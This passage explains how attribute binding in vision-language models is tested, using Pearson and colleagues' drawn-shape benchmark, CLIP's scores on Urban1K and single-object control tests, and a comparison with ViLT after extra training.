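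Pearson and colleagues defend simple images partly for this reason. They also point out that a model can solve some photographic benchmarks by comparing the captions and ignoring the image. Photographs can also make a task easier in other ways. CLIP ranked the right image first for 42.8% of the long captions in Urban1K, a collection of city scenes, compared with 3.5% for the drawn shapes. The city scenes differ in many details, so CLIP can often find the right one without binding every attribute to the correct object.

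The argument works only if the test isolates the ability in question. CLIP's 3.5% can't count as a pure binding failure, because CLIP also confuses pentagons with hexagons. A model might also fail because drawings are unlike its training images or because it misunderstands the request, as may have happened when text-to-image models ignored the sizes in their prompts. Testing the same objects one at a time helps to rule out these other explanations. Before any extra training, CLIP recognised 87% of Pearson and colleagues' held-out single objects but chose correctly in only 34% of the two-object tests with swapped labels. The unfamiliar style of the images therefore can't explain most of the drop.

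Even a well-isolated failure is evidence only about the model that failed. CLIP scored 23% on held-out combinations after extra training, while ViLT, also from 2021, reached 83% on the same combinations.
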